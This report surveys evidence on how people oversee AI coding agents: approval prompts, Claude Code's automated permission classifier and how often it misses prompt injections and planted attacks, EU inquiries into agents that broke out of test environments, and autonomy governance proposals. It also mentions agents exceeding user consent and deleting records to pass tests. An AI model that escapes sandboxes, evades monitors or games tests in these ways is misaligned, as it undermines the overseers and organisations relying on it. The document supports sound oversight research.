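### Developers' estimates of their own speed

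In early 2025, METR ran a trial that measured how AI tools affected experienced developers' speed and compared the result with the developers' own estimates. METR decided at random whether its 16 developers could use AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

Those tools are now long out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

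METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI, and others declined to take part. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take them 20 hours by hand. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long a task had taken.

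The second experiment therefore can't show whether developers still misjudge their speed, though METR remains cautious about self-reported speedups. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR asked mainly about the value of their work rather than its speed, because AI can change which tasks people take on. The answers are still self-assessments. A developer who correctly judges the time saved may still be wrong about whether the code works.

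### Experienced users of Claude Code

Surveys and timed tasks say little about how people supervise an agent from day to day. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval, meaning that it never stopped to ask permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

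Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which the company describes as a form of active monitoring. This is plausible, but several other explanations fit the numbers.

One explanation is selection. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day, including weekends. These heavy users may have liked auto-approval from the start. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always use it and 800 never do. If 100 of the first group and 150 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share using auto-approval doubles from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour.

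In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 88% of daily users of AI tools viewed them favourably. In 2026, after daily use had spread, 71% did, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The earlier daily users were probably, in part, people who already liked AI. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that trust was higher among developers who used agents more, but worry about over-reliance did not vary with use. A survey taken at one time can't show whether using agents made people trust them or trusting agents made people use them more.

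Habit is another explanation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Some may turn on auto-approval to get rid of the prompts, without deciding that the agent deserves more trust. The product also asked for approval by default at the time, so new users who never changed the setting counted as cautious.

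The rise in interruptions could partly follow from the rise in auto-approval. A user who approves each action can redirect the agent at the next prompt, but one who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. For this to explain the whole rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the rest:

0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

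That difference is very large, so something else probably contributed, such as the harder tasks that Anthropic thinks experienced users may attempt. But a smaller difference would still account for part of the rise.

Users interrupt agents for mixed reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which fits skilled monitoring. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, also found that people mostly stepped in to correct a misunderstood task rather than to stop a risky action.

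More interruptions do not always mean better supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. Whether those users interrupt often enough depends on how many turns went wrong.

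A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives the skilled reading some indirect support. Claude rated users' expertise in about 400,000 sessions. A novice's prompt led to about five actions, and an expert's to about twelve. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success in 15% of cases and novices in 4%.

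People who know their subject seem able to give an agent more autonomy and still get good results. But this expertise is knowledge of the task, which a user can still lack after 750 sessions. The expertise ratings also overlap with the measure of success, because Claude rated users partly on what they asked it to verify, and a session needed evidence such as passing tests to count as a verified success. Someone who asks for tests could therefore score higher on both.

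Anthropic could test the alternatives by following the same people over time. If those who reached 750 sessions had already used auto-approval 40% of the time in their first 50 sessions, selection would explain the difference. To test for skill, researchers would need to judge a sample of turns independently, then count how often users interrupted the bad ones and left the good ones alone, as in the example of 100 suggestions.

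A person's skill can also be uneven. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Some of those actions may have been harmless, and the figure doesn't show whether people notice the dangerous ones. But an employer shouldn't assume that a careful code reviewer is equally careful about approving commands.

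### Remedies that researchers have tested

Code completion tools can highlight the parts of a suggestion that may be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, 2023) compared three versions of a completion tool in a study with 30 programmers. One had no highlights, one highlighted the tokens the model had been least likely to generate, and one highlighted the tokens that programmers were predicted to be most likely to edit. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits with the predicted-edit highlights, but highlights based on the model's probabilities were no better than having no highlights.

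The difference makes sense because a model may assign similar probabilities to two equally good variable names, which the programmer doesn't need to check, and a high probability to a faulty rule about duplicate payments. A confidence score has the same weakness unless someone has checked it against results and found, for example, that about nine in ten of the answers marked "90%" are right. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how people review agents' pull requests, cites research in which showing uncertainty improved people's judgement of automated systems. The highlighting study suggests that the benefit depends heavily on which uncertainty the tool shows.

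Reminders can help in chat. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated ChatGPT's responses and observed what developers did with insecure code. Security prompts and guidelines reduced how much insecure code the developers used. However, the setting was artificial, and a reminder may lose its effect after developers have seen it many times at work.

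Another remedy is to make people think about the task before they see the AI's answer. In experiments with AI decision aids, this reduced over-reliance but took more effort. The shop's developer could write down a suspected cause of the double charges before asking the agent for a diagnosis. This would take a few minutes and make a wrong diagnosis easier to spot. The same rule would make little sense for single-line completion, because thinking through the line first would take most of the time the plugin was supposed to save.

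Making checks quicker should also help. An agent could supply a test that fails on the old payment code and passes on the new code, and a reviewer could run it in seconds.

Agents can also ask questions when they are unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. These questions show users which parts of the task the agent found unclear, which a finished pull request does not.

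Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The company did not measure whether the questions changed how much users relied on the results. The questions could even make over-reliance worse if users took silence as a sign that the agent was right, because an agent that had confidently misunderstood the payment bug would have no reason to ask.

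## Does asking users to approve each action keep an agent in check?

An approval prompt asks the user to allow an agent's next action before it runs. It protects the user only if they read the command, recognise a dangerous one and refuse it. In a 2026 study by Anthropic, people approved a clearly dangerous command about six times in seven. Software now gives most of the approvals in Claude Code. It did much better than people in Anthropic's tests, but relying on it makes responsibility for a mistake harder to assign.

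### Six ways to control an agent

Suppose the agent fixing the payment bug wants to run a command that changes a database. Claude Code offers all six common arrangements for handling this. The Feng levels in this table are approximate because the same arrangement can leave the user in different roles.

| Arrangement | What happens to the command | Feng level |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The user allows or refuses it | 1 if the user directs each step; 4 if the agent plans and the user only answers |
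| Approval of a plan | It waits until the user has accepted a plan, then depends on the mode the user picks | 2 or 3 during planning |
| Allow-list | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise the harness asks or refuses | 4, or 5 if the harness never asks |
| Automated check | A second model allows or blocks it | 5, or 4 when the harness turns to the user |
| Sandbox | It runs, but can reach only certain files and networks | Any |
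| No check | It runs | 5 |

Approving a plan can be the last time a person reviews what an agent does. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how Claude Code explores the project, writes a plan and waits for the user to edit it, send it back or accept it. One way of accepting the plan also switches the session to Auto mode, in which the automated check replaces the user's review.

Allow-lists are meant for narrow exceptions, such as letting the agent run the project's tests, but many people write much broader rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active terminal users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and that many of these rules allowed almost anything. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands,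 and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks off. So before the automated check became the default, many users who nominally approved each action had approved most actions in advance.

In the automated check, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A fast first pass allows or flags each command, and the classifier reasons at length only about the flagged ones. When it blocks a command, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

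Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. A team that turns it on to avoid approval prompts may lose some useful questions too.

A sandbox, unlike an approval prompt, still works when nobody is paying attention. But someone has to configure it for each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't catch mistakes in the work done inside it, so it would not stop the agent from writing a rule that charges customers twice. Anthropic recommends running an agent with no check on its actions only inside an isolated container or virtual machine.

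### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with how the automated check handled the same commands.

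Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

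A tired person clicking through prompts is a poor backup for the check. In this study, requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check stopped alone. At their usual rate of 13.6%, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They caught 6, so those commands were apparently harder for people too.

The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But unless the vendor randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, the drop could also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly see more prompts.

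### How much the study can support

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the product the default. The gap is so large that modest bias would not reverse it, but people would probably score higher at work than they did in the study. The testers had no stake in the code. A developer who knows that the shop's live database has "prod" in its name may notice a dangerous command that a stranger would miss. Some testers may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test could do damage.

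Other features could have made the task easier than real work. The planted command was clearly dangerous and had replaced an ordinary one, so it may have looked out of place. A real agent's mistake usually comes with a plausible reason, as when it deletes duplicate records to make a test pass. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had earlier tested the check on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

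The same earlier test included a harder set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined involved the question of whether the user had really consented to the action. Other automated checks can have trouble with authorisation too. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), an independent test of language models used as guardrails, found that some models were far worse than others at judging paired cases correctly.

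Anthropic says that for someone who reviews every action carefully, moving to the check is arguably a step backwards. The study does not contradict this, because it measured how people typically behave, not how well a careful reviewer can do. But an employer can't easily tell whether its reviewers are careful.

### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and assessed whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the Auto mode sessions.

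This evidence comes from real work, but users chose their own modes. If developers switched to manual approval for their riskiest jobs, manual sessions would contain more harm even if the two methods worked equally well. Anthropic also doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged more harmless sessions in Auto mode, the percentage there would fall even if Auto mode prevented no harm.

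Attack tests differ on how much the check adds. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attempt 720 prompt injections on each model it tested, and none succeeded against three Claude models in Auto mode. But with the checks off, only 0.09% of attempts on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so the models account for nearly all of that result. The difference was larger in tests of OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 6% with Codex's automatic review.

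In another pilot, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in recordings of coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were designed to find its weaknesses, so neither figure estimates how often it fails in normal use.

### Where human review works better

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but they reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this, probably correctly, as evidence that people examine plans more closely. A plan appears once, in ordinary language, while the user is still thinking about the task, whereas an approval prompt may be the sixtieth that afternoon and contain a long shell command.

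The two percentages do not measure how well people detect danger. Most single actions are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A user may also reject a plan because it is too elaborate or because they have changed their mind. For example, the payment developer might send back a plan that adds a database field when a smaller fix would do. That feedback is valuable, but it concerns the plan's design rather than its safety, and the plan might not mention the command that later deletes the wrong records.

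So it makes sense to have people review the plan, let software review routine commands, and keep a few prompts for actions with serious consequences. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes some customers who already work this way. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves Auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has set the check not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. Anthropic selected these satisfied customers, but their exceptions are still informative because they show where enthusiasts want a person to decide.

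*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar design for agents that help scientists run large computing jobs. The agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, where a change could alter the agents' own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. But users can choose an "autopilot" level that removes confirmation altogether.

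Deciding which prompts to remove is harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority one type of action at a time, with separate records for each type. It cites a practitioner's proposal to stop asking about an action once people approve it unchanged about 95% of the time, but notes that no measurement supports that number. Anthropic's study gives a stronger reason to doubt it. After 50 prompts, testers were approving about 95% of the dangerous commands, so a command that should never run could have met the threshold. A high approval rate is useful evidence only if the reviewers were paying attention. The shop could test this by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request that a careful reviewer should refuse.

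### Defaults by surface and plan

Most people keep the default setting, so it largely determines which arrangement they use. In Claude Code, the default has depended on the user's plan, how they access the model, and whether anyone is present.

| 2026 | Individual and Team plans, in the terminal or VS Code | Enterprise plans, API keys and cloud providers, in the terminal or VS Code | Unattended runs |
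|---|---|---|---|
| Before 14 August | Manual | Manual | Manual |
| From 14 August | Auto | Manual, with Auto available | Manual |
| From 28 September | Auto | Auto | Varied (see below) |

Anthropic said in August that it was leaving Auto mode optional for Enterprise and API customers to give administrators time to review the change. Six weeks later, it wrote in its changelog that interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code would start in Auto mode on every plan and provider. By December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed the same default for current versions, while older versions kept the previous rules. Two colleagues on the same Enterprise plan could therefore start in different modes if only one had updated.

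In unattended runs, a script starts the agent and nobody can answer a prompt. On 29 September Anthropic made Auto the default for some of these runs, including those through outside cloud providers, but on 16 October it changed them back to Manual.

A company could avoid these changes by setting its own default beforehand, since updates leave that setting alone, but many probably had not. In *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, a software blogger's guide, Ganglani (2026) complains that an update may have loosened a team's oversight without anyone signing off. Whether it loosened oversight is debatable if the check catches more than people do. The complaint about sign-off is stronger, since a bank that had approved a tool because it asked for permission before acting would want to review a version that mostly doesn't ask.

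The old default for large customers was less protective in one respect. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), which maps where coding tools require a human decision, notes that Auto mode's automated check blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. It found no equivalent gate in Claude Code outside Auto mode. Enterprise sessions in August therefore started without that gate, although a developer in Manual mode could still refuse the merge command when prompted.

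Settings do not always carry over between interfaces either. As of September, a project could set its terminal sessions to start in plan mode, but the VS Code extension ignored that setting. Claude Code does not let a project's own files switch a session to Auto mode, which is a sensible precaution because a developer may have downloaded the project from a stranger.

On 22 October, Anthropic said that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and Team plans. It said Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations. Many users of those apps are not programmers, but Anthropic says its published data cover only Claude Code. Mistakes in other kinds of work are often harder to undo than a bad edit to code, so the coding results may not apply to that work.

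### Who answers for a missed action

Suppose the shop's agent deletes the duplicate records from the live database. In Manual mode, the log shows that the developer clicked "yes", but if the click came after 50 other prompts, it is weak evidence that the developer understood the command. The shop could blame the developer, but the prompts would have given it little protection, and part of the fault would lie with whoever expected one person to answer hundreds of them attentively.

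In Auto mode, nobody at the shop decided on that deletion. The developer set the task, an administrator chose the mode or kept the default, and Anthropic built the check and chose the default. Anthropic warns that Auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Kunsman accepts that division of responsibility, telling Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

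That is easier to accept for someone who chose the mode. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026), a developer, writes that he switched it on in June, knew what it did and considered any mistake his own. He sees the default differently because it also applies to people who never thought about it. A developer who has never heard of the setting has hardly accepted its risks. The shop's administrator has a weaker excuse, being able to set the default or remove Auto mode for everyone. The customers whose records are gone will hold the shop responsible either way, much as Air Canada's passenger held the airline responsible for its chatbot.

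The shop can at least find out what allowed the command, if it collects the right logs. On 15 October, Anthropic added the permission mode and the check's verdict to the records that Claude Code can export, so an investigator can tell whether the check or a permission rule made the decision. The shop still has to decide who is responsible for relying on that check or rule.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises organisations to decide, before they adopt the tool, which mode each group of staff starts in, who may change it, and who is accountable when an agent acts. It also warns against relying on instruction files, because they only express preferences, whereas permission rules are enforced and users cannot unset a managed policy. If the shop wants a named person to answer for every change to live payment records, it needs more than a line in CLAUDE.md. It needs a rule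 that forces a prompt for commands that make these changes, which Claude Code respects even in Auto mode. It also needs to keep other prompts few enough that the person reads this one.

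## Which rules apply to a surface or an autonomy level?

The EU's AI Act, the broadest AI law now in force, assigns duties by a company's role and by what people use the system for. It has no separate rules for chat pages, editors or agents, or for particular autonomy levels. Rules written for specific interfaces or autonomy levels are mostly found in proposals, company policies and the contribution rules of open-source projects.

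### Roles and uses under the EU AI Act

The Act applies to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Ropes & Gray's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark, even if it is free.

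The model company provides the model behind the shop's website assistant. The firm that built the assistant would usually be the assistant's provider, and the shop would be the deployer. But if the shop commissioned the assistant and put its own name on it, the shop could be the provider.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, which the National Law Review says include AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Ranking job applicants would be high-risk even if a manager did it on a chat page, while fixing the payment bug would not normally be high-risk on any surface.

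Suppose the shop does want help ranking applicants. Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

| | Chat page | Product built on an API | Agentic platform |
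|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the hiring system | Possibly the shop | Usually the integrator | The platform, if it sells the agent for hiring; otherwise possibly the shop |
| Logs | Chat history, which users can often delete | The integrator has to build them, since model providers usually keep API content for no more than 30 days | Session logs, if someone keeps them for six months |
| Human oversight | A manager reads the ranking and decides | The integrator has to build a way to override it | Someone must be able to step in before the agent sends rejections |

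The shop might be the provider in the first column because, under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Lawyers could argue about whether pasting applications into a chat page counts as such a change.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates for high-risk systems. The general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to August 2028.

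| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, and a duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Additional bans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

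Some duties already affect ordinary use. Providers and deployers must support the AI literacy of staff who operate AI systems for them, according to Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *AI Act timeline*. This duty would cover the shop's developers whether they use a chat page or an agent. Certain systems must also tell people they are dealing with AI, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports.

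### The inquiries into escaped agents

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have further duties, including addressing the risk of AI acting outside human control. The Commission is now looking at whether OpenAI and Anthropic met these duties when their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

The two companies briefed the Commission in the summer. In October its AI Office sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the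 replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Whether the Act applies may depend largely on its exemption for research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules apply only once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources described another possible argument, that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

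The official's reading makes practical sense, because the victim of a break-in is no better off if the agent was only being tested. But the companies can reply that they never chose to test in real-world conditions, and that an accident shouldn't cause research to be treated as a product. The Commission has asked whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU, and the answer would matter a great deal under the official's reading.

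### Official guidance on agents

Governments have also published guidance on AI agents, but it creates no legal duties of its own. For example, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access and do before deploying it, make named people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly.

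In the United States, NIST published lessons from a workshop with about 140 experts on the tools agents use. One of its classifications combines what a tool may do with where it operates:

| | Read only | Limited changes | Broad changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted surroundings | Searching a company's own documents | Using one application | A coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted surroundings | Researching on the open web | Using a browser | Controlling a whole computer |

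This grid is more useful than a surface's name for setting permissions. The shop's repair agent starts in the top right. If it also reads bug reports that anyone can submit, it belongs in the bottom row, because one of those reports could contain a prompt injection. The product and its autonomy level don't change.

Sector regulators can be stricter. The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy requires human participation or oversight when banks use AI for strategic functions, which include approving credit and transfers. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) argues that this concern extends to AI that writes the code for such functions, since the bank remains responsible for the code it runs.

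### Three proposals for an agent that deploys code

Suppose the shop's agent can now fix the payment code, test it and deploy the change without help. Three proposals would limit the agent in different ways.

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. The agent's maker would give an independent body a private working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The body might be a government institute, a non-profit such as METR or a company. It would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The repair agent might get level 4 because it always asks before putting a change live.

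The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so adding a tool that can edit the database would invalidate it. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster renewal for minor updates, but coding harnesses change so often that somebody would constantly have to decide which updates count as minor.

*Separating Capability from Permission*, written by researchers at ExxonMobil, leaves the decision to the organisation using the agent. *Separating Capability from Permission* rates what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what it may do from A1 to A5:

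| Allowed level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out a small task when called | Run the work themselves |
| A2 | Recommend | Decide and act |
| A3 | Carry out a workflow, with approval, a way to reverse its actions or another way to limit harm | Supervise |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
| A5 | Run operations under a policy | Write the policy |

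A system's capability limits how much autonomy it can have. The repair agent can plan and finish open-ended work, which makes it C4, so its highest possible autonomy level is A4. Reviewers then lower the level, if necessary, until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the organisation has to redesign the system.

The ExxonMobil researchers treat a commit to a code repository as reversible, unlike a command to a chemical plant. Deploying payment code falls between the two. The shop can restore the old version in minutes, but it would have to find and refund every customer charged in the meantime. It might therefore choose A3, letting the agent commit freely but requiring approval to deploy.

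ExxonMobil made a similar choice for an agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The agent is rated C4 but runs at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use. Its component agents are each rated C3, and the higher rating comes from the way they work together. The researchers don't report whether running the agent at A3 prevented any failures.

Kang would instead sort each coding task into a tier by its regulatory impact, how directly it affects customers, whether the organisation can reverse it and how sensitive the data are. In Tier 1, a person approves the approach before the agent writes any code, and also approves the deployment. In Tier 2, a person approves only the deployment. In Tier 3, the agent deploys automatically and the organisation monitors the result.

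The payment fix affects customers directly, so it goes to Tier 2. A bank's code for approving transfers would go to Tier 1, and an extra field in an internal log to Tier 3.

Kang intends uncertain cases to go to Tier 1, but the published decision procedure doesn't always do that. It sends anything that directly affects customers to Tier 2 before it checks how confident the classification is. A customer-facing task therefore gets Tier 2 even when the information about it is as doubtful as that which would put an internal task in Tier 1. The customer check also comes before the check for code that a regulated function depends on directly, which causes the same problem. Moving both later checks ahead of the customer check would fix this.

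Kang estimates that graded oversight would preserve about 91% of the speed of unsupervised agents:

0.70 × 98% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% ≈ 91%

The first number in each pair is the share of work in Tiers 3, 2 and 1, and the second is the speed retained. All six numbers are assumptions. A payments team with 10% of its work in Tier 3, 50% in Tier 2 and 40% in Tier 1 would keep only about 74% of the speed, even if Kang's speed figures are right.

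A type of task can move to a lighter tier if it has had at least 20 clean deployments in a row with no anomalies, reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of its changes, and compliance staff approve. Twenty is a small sample, since even if one deployment in 20 were faulty, the chance of a clean run would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A low rejection rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped checking the changes.

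Applied to the payment agent, the proposals differ mainly in who decides and when the decision has to change:

| Proposal | What it rates | Who decides | Result | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | One configuration of the agent | An independent body | Level 4 at most | A new model, prompt, tool or environment |
| Allowed Autonomy Level | The agent in a particular use | The shop | Capable of C4, allowed A3 | A change in the risk or the shop's safeguards |
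| Graded oversight | Each coding task | A fixed procedure, using the shop's information | Tier 2 | An incident, a new rule or a long clean record |

In all three cases, the shop relies on a person to approve the deployment. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4. They point out that an agent that can do something risky after one easy approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

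### Regulating the interface

Other researchers would regulate what users see and can control. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and found six features that regulators could require. They draw on laws that already regulate interfaces in other areas, such as those requiring an easy way to unsubscribe from marketing emails. Requiring a control can also force changes to the underlying system, because a stop button is useless unless the system can stop.

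| Feature | What the user could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | Follow the work and notice unsafe steps | The stated reasoning may be inaccurate, and too much detail is hard to follow |
| Transfer of control | Pause the agent or take over | Deciding what happens to an action already under way |
| Watch mode | Supervise directly on sensitive sites, while the agent captures less information | People can watch without paying attention |
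| Custom rules | Say which actions need approval | Rules can be ambiguous or malicious |
| Editable memory | Correct or delete what the agent has stored about them | Companies can bury the option in a menu |
| Sandbox status | See that the agent is isolated, and whether the isolation is working | A poor measure could give false reassurance |

Feng and colleagues would start with the features that companies have least reason to add. Many products already show an agent's reasoning, partly because users like it. Many also show that the agent works in a sandbox, but few show the sandbox's condition, such as its age or any sign that activity has leaked out. Buyers are unlikely to choose a product because it shows this information, and a warning might put them off.

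The incidents at Anthropic, where supposedly sealed test environments were open to the internet, support this priority. A status display that checked for outside connections could have exposed the mistake if someone had looked at it, while one that only repeated the intended settings would have shown the environments as sealed.

The proposal suits chat pages, editors and platforms with a screen. An API has no screen of its own, so the integrator would have to build the required features and might need to get information about the sandbox from another company. When a script starts an agent overnight, an alert or an automatic shutdown would be more useful than a display.

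The researchers also want regulators to test required features on users before relying on them. They recommend studying the rules against "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they did not intend. A company could technically offer editable memory but make it so tedious to use that almost nobody does.

### Safety disclosure across 30 agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index gives some idea of what safety information companies publish voluntarily. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items.

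| Type of agent | Number of agents | Items with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Disclosure was therefore weakest for the types of agent that can run with the least supervision. The browser agent Perplexity Comet operated at autonomy levels 4 to 5, and the researchers found no safety evaluation specific to it. But the categories don't quite match delivery surfaces. The chat group includes Claude Code, the only agent with information on all eight items, and the index leaves out tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot.

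Half of the agents' developers referred to a published safety framework, but 25 of the 30 agents had no public results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute because it can't cover the tools and permissions that a later product adds.

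Enterprise products often leave safeguards to the customer. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but customers can set agents to start automatically and act without approval. Customers make that choice without being able to inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee every use. Staufer and colleagues also found no documented default of telling people they were dealing with AI for 21 of the 30 agents. Since August 2026, companies offering such agents in the EU have needed to check whether the Act's disclosure duty applies to them.

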